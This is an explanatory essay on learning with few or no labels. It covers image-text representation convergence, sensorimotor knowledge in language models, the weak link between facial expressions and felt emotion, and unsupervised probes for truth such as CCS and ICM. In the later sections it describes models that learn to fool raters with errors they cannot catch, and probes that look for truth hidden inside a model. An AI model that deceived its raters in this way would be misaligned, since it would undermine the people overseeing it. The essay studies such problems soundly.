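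Matching words to images is easier when some of the pairs are already known. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues, who wanted to model how children learn words. They gave their program some matched pairs of words and images, then had it match two new words to two new images, so guessing would be right half the time. The program was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83.

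### Do models of text and images converge?

Matching without pairs would become much more powerful if all good models arranged the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on a single model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things people see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

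Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then calculated the overlap:

s = (number of items on both lists) / 10

The average of s over all the images is the alignment score. Huh and colleagues found that it was higher for stronger language models.

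Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. The score was 0.135, so the two lists shared between one and two items on average, compared with about a tenth of an item by chance. When the researchers drew the neighbours from 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024, the score fell to 0.008.

The original agreement can be real despite this drop, because the larger collection tests finer detail. An image's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are far more like it than its ten nearest among 1,024. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might pick out cars seen from the same angle, while the language model picks out captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the score stayed about the same. Pairs of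 vision models also kept their agreement in the larger collection, so size alone does not explain the drop. The most likely explanation is that text and images lead to similar broad categories but different arrangements within them.

Other critics have also narrowed the hypothesis. Some similarity measures rise with a model's size even when nothing has converged, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this. After the correction, it finds that models converge on which items are close neighbours, but finds little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disagrees about the overall arrangement, finding that models agree on which items are related even across the whole space, but much less on exact distances.

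The exact distances broke the tie between the two matchings of the four colours. If models of text and images both place green close to blue and red close to orange, but differ on whether the similarity is 6 or 7, both matchings fit again.

Poor captions seem to cause some of the disagreement. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models. A model's score on a general knowledge test correlated with its alignment to a vision model at 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, but at 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Alignment also rose with science test scores, but not significantly with mathematics scores. With good captions, the best pairs of separately trained language and vision models had alignment scores above 0.3. This was higher than the score for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions,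 but well below the score of about 0.5 for two models trained on the same kind of data.

Two studies from autumn 2026 differ on how well the representations in language and vision models align. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines the directions inside a model that make it more likely to produce a given word. A single rotation, fitted on a subset of words, approximately aligns these directions across language and vision models. Rotating a word's direction from a text-only model and inserting it into a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image changes how that model describes the region. But Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, find that no linear formula fully aligns the representations of images and text. They attribute this to the data, so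 they expect the mismatch to persist in larger models. Both results could be right, since the rotation is only approximate. Fitting the rotation also requires anchors, which are words whose directions the researchers have already paired.

Even perfect agreement between models would not settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose something in a model becomes active whenever a picture shows a horse, and also when it shows a cow on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in another model does not decide between the two. Ramidi and Scharp also reject the inference that shared structure reveals a deeper level of reality. They point out that all the data come from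 humans on Earth, so models could agree because they have learned the same human way of dividing up the world.

### Smell, touch and movement

Colour and pitch are favourable cases because people have measured and written about them in great detail. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of knowledge, using 4,442 English words and human ratings from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. Some questions had no direct link to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing a word refers to is. Others asked how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body. For example, one asked how much someone experiences "flower" by smelling.

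The researchers gave the questions to four models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. At first, the models often replied that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

People's ratings differ, so Xu and colleagues compared how closely a model agreed with individual people to how closely those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of questions on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

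| Model | Not tied to a sense (7 questions) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models fell short of human agreement on every question about the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better, but it also did worse on these questions than on the others. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

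They also asked whether training on images explained GPT-4's advantage. If so, GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 should have been largest on questions closely related to sight, and it was. How closely a question was related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in that improvement, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

This is suggestive, but the models in each pair differed in more than their training on images, and the companies have not published the details. Marjieh and colleagues compared GPT-4 with earlier GPT models and reached the opposite conclusion, because GPT-4 had improved as much on pitch (0.16) as on colour (0.15). Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4, so images may not have been necessary for GPT-4's results.

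A model could score low because it lacks the knowledge or because it uses the rating scale differently from people. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They then calculated how similar the words in a separate set of 1,572 were to one another, first from the model's ratings and then from people's. The correlation between the two results rose from 0.19 before the training to 0.72 after it. Training on Dutch ratings of the six senses instead raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. It also improved the model's ratings for movement, which the Dutch data did not cover.

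The model could not have learned how everything else smells or feels from ratings of a few thousand words. It must already have had information that separates, say, things people handle from things they only hear, and it learned from the ratings how to turn that information into scores. A few named colour samples likewise let a model use a large amount of structure it already has. Training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped much less. GPT-4o mini also learned from images, so the experiment does not show how much of this information came from text.

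*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* points out that such data is also limited because people usually rated each word on its own. A single score for how much people experience "bat" with their hands, for example, has to cover both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. The paper therefore provides ratings of ambiguous words in sentences.

### What people born blind know

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison to a model that has learned about colours only from text. The philosophers John Locke and David Hume thought that such people could not have a coherent idea of colour. As Abdou and colleagues note, later studies found that blind adults understand which colours are similar and what colours familiar objects usually are.

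The psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared what blind and sighted adults know about the appearance of animals. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two groups agreed on most aspects of appearance but differed on colour.

That is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out much of what they know from the kind of animal and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and wings. But blind people can't work out in this way that a flamingo is pink, so they depend on somebody mentioning it, and people often leave out the obvious, as Michael noted.

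Language models have a similar weakness. Abdou and colleagues cite several studies in which models were worse at learning how things look than what they are and what they are used for. The comparison is limited, though, because a blind person can feel a cat's fur and ask a friend what colour it is, whereas a text-only model has to rely on what people have already written.

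## Emotions in faces

Emotion recognition software takes a picture of a face and returns one of a few labels, such as "happy" or "angry". The task looks much like reading a handwritten digit, but the label can refer to three different things. Suppose a photograph shows Anna stepping off the train on Tuesday with her eyebrows drawn together. The target could be:

- the *facial movement*, which is that she lowered her brows
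- the *perceived emotion*, which is whatever someone looking at the picture would name, perhaps annoyance
- the *felt emotion*, which might have been nothing worse than mild curiosity as she tried to read a distant sign

Of the things a program might infer from a picture of a face, the picture comes closest to determining the facial movement. Psychologists record these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers the visible actions of the face without interpreting them. Unit 1 is raising the inner corners of the eyebrows, and unit 4 is lowering the eyebrows. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces and emotions, reports that programs matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit laboratory pictures taken from the front. On everyday photographs in a 2017 competition, the figure was below 83%.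 Better programs and more varied training examples can narrow that gap, because an expert can usually see the movement in the picture.

The emotion perceived in a face depends on who is looking. People in large societies usually pick the expected word for a posed face when they choose from a short list, but they agree less when they supply their own words. Barrett and colleagues describe Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea who interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, although Western textbooks call it fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that also found little evidence of universal emotion perception. An image can therefore have a correct label for perceived emotion only once someone has specified whose opinion counts.

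### How often a feeling shows

Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. In a typical study, researchers show people something meant to cause an emotion, such as a film clip, and record their faces. People made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15% to 25% for individual emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expected expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32.

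Durán and Fernández-Dols later published another version of that analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found that the average co-occurrence of emotions and their predicted expressions was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones, and that the correlation was 0.30. They concluded that the six most studied emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise) do not reliably occur with their expected faces.

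Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that the association is stronger than 76% of those in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. They also argue that it would have been even stronger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included more studies, such as those measuring amusement as a form of happiness.

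Both conclusions are reasonable, because a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings affect faces but a poor basis for judging how one person feels. Suppose someone uses the strength of a person's smile to guess whether that person is happier than average. If smile strength and happiness both follow a bell curve, the guess will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The smile would provide about 0.07 bits of information about the person's happiness.

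The strongest evidence that faces carry more information than this comes from a much larger study. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to videos, along with their reports of how they felt. Facial expressions predicted 12 dimensions of emotional experience, so research limited to six emotions and their textbook faces may miss a good deal. However, a pattern that is clear across this many recordings can still be too weak to show what one person felt.

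Software also needs a different probability from the one that most of these studies measure. They report how often angry people scowl, while the software has to estimate how often scowling people are angry:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) P(anger) / P(scowl)

As a made-up example, suppose people are angry 5% of the time, and scowl 20% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise. In 10,000 moments, they would scowl in 100 of the 500 angry ones and 475 of the 9,500 others. Only about 17% of scowls would occur during anger, and a program that relied on scowls would miss 80% of the angry moments. Barrett and colleagues note that most studies do not report how often people make a face without feeling the expected emotion.

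People also use their faces to communicate. In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won, only eight smiled with raised cheeks and creased eyes, which psychologists have often treated as a sign of real happiness. All eight were interacting with other people at the time.

Researchers in these studies also can't directly check what a person felt. Running a program shows its output, but no instrument can reliably distinguish anger from fear. In anger, for instance, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore mostly ask people how they feel, and people may not know or may not find the right words. Errors in those reports weaken the measured correlation, so the true correlation between faces and feelings could be higher than 0.30.

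### What the labels record

People who build training sets can't observe feelings directly, so they label faces using substitutes. One method is to ask people to pose an emotion and use the requested emotion as the label. *Overconfident, but angry at least* reports that on two standard picture sets of this general kind, the commercial program FaceReader gave the expected label 88% of the time, compared with 85% for people.

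The label on a posed face records the emotion the person was trying to show, which the person usually did not feel. A program can therefore score well by learning the conventions people use when they pose. Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces follow those conventions much more closely than spontaneous ones do. Even skilled posers produce less uniform faces when they work from a situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderately consistent and distinctive faces.

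In *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* (2026), software outperformed three human raters at identifying which emotion people had been told to display. It was correct for 68.3% of recordings, while the raters scored between 52% and 65%. These scores measure how often answers matched the instruction, so they do not show that the software was better at recognizing what people felt.

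The other common substitute is to show pictures to annotators and use their answers. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) examined 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions, each from 0 to 7. Image generators made all the portraits, so no one in them felt anything and the ratings can only describe how the faces look.

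The experts often disagreed. They rated one portrait 7, 0, 0 and 3 for relief. Hallmen and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which compares the squared differences between two sets of ratings with the differences expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (observed squared differences) / (squared differences expected by chance)

Agreement between two experts averaged only 0.202 across all 40 emotions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.468 for the five emotions they agreed about most, including anger and amusement.

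The people who made the portraits had concluded that vision-language models, which take both images and text, were on average little better at this task than random guessing. However, one of their prompts required a list of exactly 25 emotions for every face. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with that prompt and 0.432 with another that set no number. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked 11 smaller open models a yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability each model gave to "yes". The table shows the results for the five clearest emotions.

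| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Models' written ratings with one expert | 0.425 |
| One expert with another | 0.468 |
| Models' probabilities of "yes" with one expert | 0.553 |
| Average of three experts with the fourth | 0.563 |

All 11 models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. Individual experts have quirks that partly cancel out in an average, and the models probably come closer to that average opinion. This is a real achievement if the target is perceived emotion, but agreement with experts, however high, is not evidence about felt emotion.

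Newer tests often reuse labels from older ones. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduced FERBench, which tests 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A survey, *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), lists the sources of FERBench's 11,072 images, including RAF-DB and AffectNet, two older collections of photographs that people labelled by eye. A stronger model can match those labels more closely, but they still record what annotators saw in the faces.

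### Adding the situation

Observers judge the emotion in a face differently when they know what has just happened. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, Han and Gratch (2025) used 100 videos of people playing a game for lottery tickets. Two players each choose to split the pot or try to steal it, and a player who chooses to split can lose everything to one who steals. Each video shows a player's face on learning the result. Some annotators saw only the face, some read only what had happened, and some had both.

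A theory called Bayesian cue integration predicts how people combine the two. If e is the emotion, f the face and c the context, then

P(e | f, c) ∝ P(e | f) P(e | c) / P(e)

Reading emotion in a face, like reading old handwriting, requires weighing what is visible against what is likely. Suppose that joy and distress are the only options and are equally common to begin with. A player's smile alone makes joy 80% likely, while having just lost the pot alone makes it 10% likely. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for joy and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for distress, so the probability of joy is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

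Han and Gratch found that people give more weight to the face when it moves a lot. When people had information about both the face and the situation, 82% of their judgments for the most expressive faces were closer to those based on the face alone than to those based on the situation alone. For the least expressive faces, face and situation mattered equally.

They also tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on four frames from each video. When the model was also given the result of the game, its correlation with human judgments of how pleasant the player's emotion was rose from 0.20 to 0.58. For judgments of which emotion it was, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The result added information that the frames lacked, but the model was still being compared with observers' opinions rather than the player's actual feelings. For example, a player who had privately expected to lose might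 have felt much better than the observers assumed.

In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash videos of people working with a robot and had it describe the people's emotions in a sentence or two. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, its descriptions scored 0.860 against those of outside observers. In a second study, its descriptions scored 0.693 against people's own accounts of how they felt.

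The drop is consistent with the difference between perceived and felt emotion, but does not prove that this difference caused it, because the two studies used different tasks and participants gave their accounts after the event. The scale is also hard to interpret, because an older system that produced only lists such as "neutral person, scissors, chair" still scored 0.771 against the observers. That system relied on the face to detect emotion, and its output tended to be negative where observers saw a person concentrating.

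In the second study, the robot made a deliberate mistake and apologised, either with a fixed sentence or with one adapted to Gemini's description of the person. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology. Gemini's descriptions matched the feelings of these 31 only slightly better than those of the other nine, and the difference was not statistically significant. An adapted apology can apparently please people even when the description behind it doesn't accurately capture how they feel.

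### The European ban

A wrong inference about someone's emotions would do more harm if an employer used it to decide whom to promote than if it only led to a mistaken apology. *Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, forbids marketing or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the systems are intended for medical or safety reasons.

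Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies to inferences from biometric data (measurements of the body, such as face images or voice recordings) and notes that it seems to leave out inferences about people's intentions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them. Recital 18 of the Act says that detecting an obvious expression such as a smile does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The law therefore separates facial movement from felt emotion, much as the research does.

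The European Commission's *Recital 44*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives the scientific reason for the ban. It says that expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person, and it lists the systems' shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had used the same three criteria. Reliability is how often people make the expected face when they feel the emotion, specificity is how rarely they make it when they don't feel it, and generalisability is whether the results hold for other people and settings.

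The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. *Teaching without emotions* argues that this imbalance is the main reason for the ban, in response to some commentators' worry that the ban would lose its justification if the technology improved. The scope of the ban supports that argument. Weak science does not explain the exception for medical uses, and it would be just as good a reason to forbid shops from reading their customers' faces, but customers can walk away, which employees and pupils usually cannot do.

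### When the target lies in the future

In his 2019 talk *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divided uses of AI into three groups. *Perception* includes identifying songs and faces, where he expected rapid progress to continue because the right answer is unambiguous. *Automating judgment* includes detecting spam and grading essays, where reasonable people can disagree. *Predicting social outcomes* includes forecasting crime and job performance, which he called "fundamentally dubious" because nobody can predict the future. He has since told Fortune that his criticism targets high-stakes predictions about people and largely does not extend to generative AI.

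His main evidence was a competition that used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed American children from birth. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, such as a child's school grades at 15 and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had about 13,000 variables per family from earlier interviews and home visits.

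The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. Narayanan says most people seem to expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8. The best models scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, which suggests that better algorithms alone would not have helped much.

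In 2024, Ian Lundberg, Matthew Salganik and colleagues explained the errors using long interviews with 40 of the families. Some of the errors came from events after the last survey, and others from circumstances that the surveys had missed or measured badly, so the data lacked the necessary information. The models also had only a few thousand families to learn from, too few for complicated patterns, so more data of the same kind could reduce that part of the error.

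Emotion recognition does not fit neatly into any one of Narayanan's groups, because its classification depends on what is being inferred. Detecting a lowered brow is perception, and labeling it as annotators would is automating judgment. Inferring what Anna felt is neither, because there was a fact about her feelings that the picture is not enough to establish. It is not prediction either, since she already had the feeling when someone took the photograph.

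The Fragile Families competition belongs in the third group, but the future is only part of what makes it hard. The difficulty of a prediction depends on how much the available data reveal about its target, whether that lies in the past, present or future. Astronomers, for example, can predict an eclipse decades ahead. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, says that social predictions have no ground truth because the outcomes have not happened yet, but the competition's organisers already had the outcomes and were withholding them for scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow for the limits of the available data when they add that the data needed for good predictions are often impossible to collect.

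Social predictions can also suffer from substitute labels. Narayanan cites COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. With 137 variables, it was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of previous offences was right about 67%. But the data record whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime, so some of that accuracy may come from predicting whom the police will arrest.

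## True statements and human preferences

People's judgments are imperfect labels for truth, just as arrests are imperfect labels for crime. When people mark statements as true or false for a training set, each mark records what somebody believed. A program trained on these marks could learn to identify true statements or to predict what the labeller would say. The two rules agree on every statement that people judge correctly, so those examples cannot separate them, much as shape and colour could both explain the labels of the coloured digits. On the statements that people misjudge, only the unwanted rule, predicting the labeller, fits the labels. If labellers are right about 95% of statements, a program that always identifies the truth would match 95% of the labels, while one that always predicts the labeller's answer would match all of them.

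*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes how a language model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. If developers instead reward a model for answers that look true to raters, it may learn to produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues doubt that larger models alone would solve this, because the fault lies in the training objective and a more capable model might simply get better at predicting the raters' judgments.

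### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They reasoned that a language model may represent truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks, and that truth has a structure few other features share: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a pattern with this structure in the model's activations:

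1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true and the other false, but the method does not receive that information.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be its last word.
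4. Train a probe that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1, with the aim of making the following loss as small as possible on average.

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version. The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing the smaller output towards zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, and outputs of 1 and 0 have a loss of zero.

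A probe that swaps true and false throughout has the same loss, so the method can separate statements into two groups but can't determine which group is true, as in the day-night game. Burns and colleagues chose between the two labelings by reporting whichever gave the higher accuracy. They note that conjunctions could settle the matter in principle. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so the group that contains such combinations must be the false one.

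The experiments covered six models and ten sets of questions, but the averages exclude one model that had trained on most of those sets. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. In one model, a prompt full of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%. A model's activations can therefore contain a correct answer that its output does not give.

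### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss does not distinguish truth from other properties. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. For 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers have zero loss, and only one is entirely correct. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe, including one with nonzero loss, and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss.

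The theorems do not determine which of these probes training will find. A simple probe can only pick up patterns that stand out in the activations, and truth might stand out most. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does by adding distracting text to the prompts.

They first tested CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews that the probe had to classify as positive or negative. CCS did well on the ordinary prompts. Then they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two simpler methods that look for the largest differences among activations did the same.

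In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt included only Alice's answers about earlier texts. These were correct except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers.

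A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. But nothing in the unlabelled data indicated which pattern corresponded to them.

Adding more conditions to the loss might rule out bananas and sheds, but Farquhar and colleagues expect other people's beliefs to be harder to rule out. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people think helps a model predict internet text, and a set of false beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. For example, an astrologer who says that Mars affects people's moods will also reject the claim that it doesn't. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworks CCS to produce a list of patterns, each with a score for how well it satisfies the consistency condition. The list shows when there are several candidates, but someone still has to decide which of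 them is truth.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a different condition. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

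where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives it, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. One is that honesty is more harmless than lying, another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests, and the other two are their opposites. Logic allows four labellings. The model gives the highest score to the one that favours honesty and correct code, since both fit its concept of harmlessness. The pretrained model thus supplies the bit that CCS left open, because it has learned from text how people use words like "harmless" and "true".

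Scoring every possible labelling would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions among them.
2. Choose an example, either new or already labelled, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
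4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks during the search. Early on, this lets the search back out of a bad start.
5. When all the examples have labels, use them to train the model or as worked examples in its prompt.

The table compares the accuracy of models that used these labels with that of models that used labels from outside, and with CCS.

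| Task | ICM | CCS | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite misconceptions) | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | – | 80.5% (correct labels) |

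People were right about the blog posts only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that human labellers could not have taught. In the comparison of replies, however, the "correct" answer is the majority vote of four people, so ICM matched a panel's opinion better than labels from single annotators did. Agreement among annotators is used there as a proxy for helpfulness, as it was for emotion.

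Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues then designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun" and that poem always counted as better. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

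Every poem showed whether it mentioned the sun, but nothing in the task made that fact matter. Checking for coherence could not have revealed the preference either, because "prefer poems with the sun" and "prefer poems without it" are equally coherent rules. A few labelled pairs would probably have been enough, but the labels would have had to come from the person who held the preference.

ICM works when the target concept is already *salient* to the model, meaning that the model readily applies it to the task. Mathematical correctness and harmlessness are salient because people have written about them at great length. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result, that methods like this succeed when the pretrained model's expectations closely approximate the process that produced the data. The search for coherent labels uses no supervision, but the process as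 a whole is semi-supervised because those expectations guide the search.

### Tests from 2026

The early results were easier to achieve than they seemed. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same tasks. Giving the model a few examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the answers, but the examples show the model what kind of task it faces. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

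They also found that correct labels had leaked into the test of truthfulness. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, and the consistency rule required the model to give the same label to answers that shared a correct label. A model that could tell London was wrong therefore also marked Saint Petersburg as wrong, even if it would have accepted Saint Petersburg when judging that answer alone. The 90.9% in the table benefits from this rule.

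Two further findings limit the case for ICM. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 improved accuracy by about ten percentage points when the labels were correct, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues did not try ICM with the larger training set. They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. In one run, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

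Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, several other probes, and the simpler feedback method, which they used in place of ICM because ICM takes much longer to run. One test used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

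In another test, the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. More prominent distractions lowered accuracy more, as Farquhar and colleagues' account would predict.

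Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on commands that were all or nearly all safe. Given one safe and one malicious sequence, none of the unsupervised methods picked out the malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of two numbers did so 87% of the time with the larger of two models. Those labels are easy to get right, and they seem to have helped the probe find a general pattern for truth. But the same kind of probe still followed political leaning on the fact-checking test, so training on easy labels does not reliably isolate truth. Many methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as about arithmetic.

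The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct answers. On questions that people cannot answer, such a method could follow the wrong pattern without anyone noticing.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) supports the worry about other people's beliefs. It compares a probe for truth with one that separates what people in a past era believed from what they did not. The two probes' directions in the model's activations are almost perpendicular, so the model represents past belief separately from truth. The paper also cautions that a truth probe may partly track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

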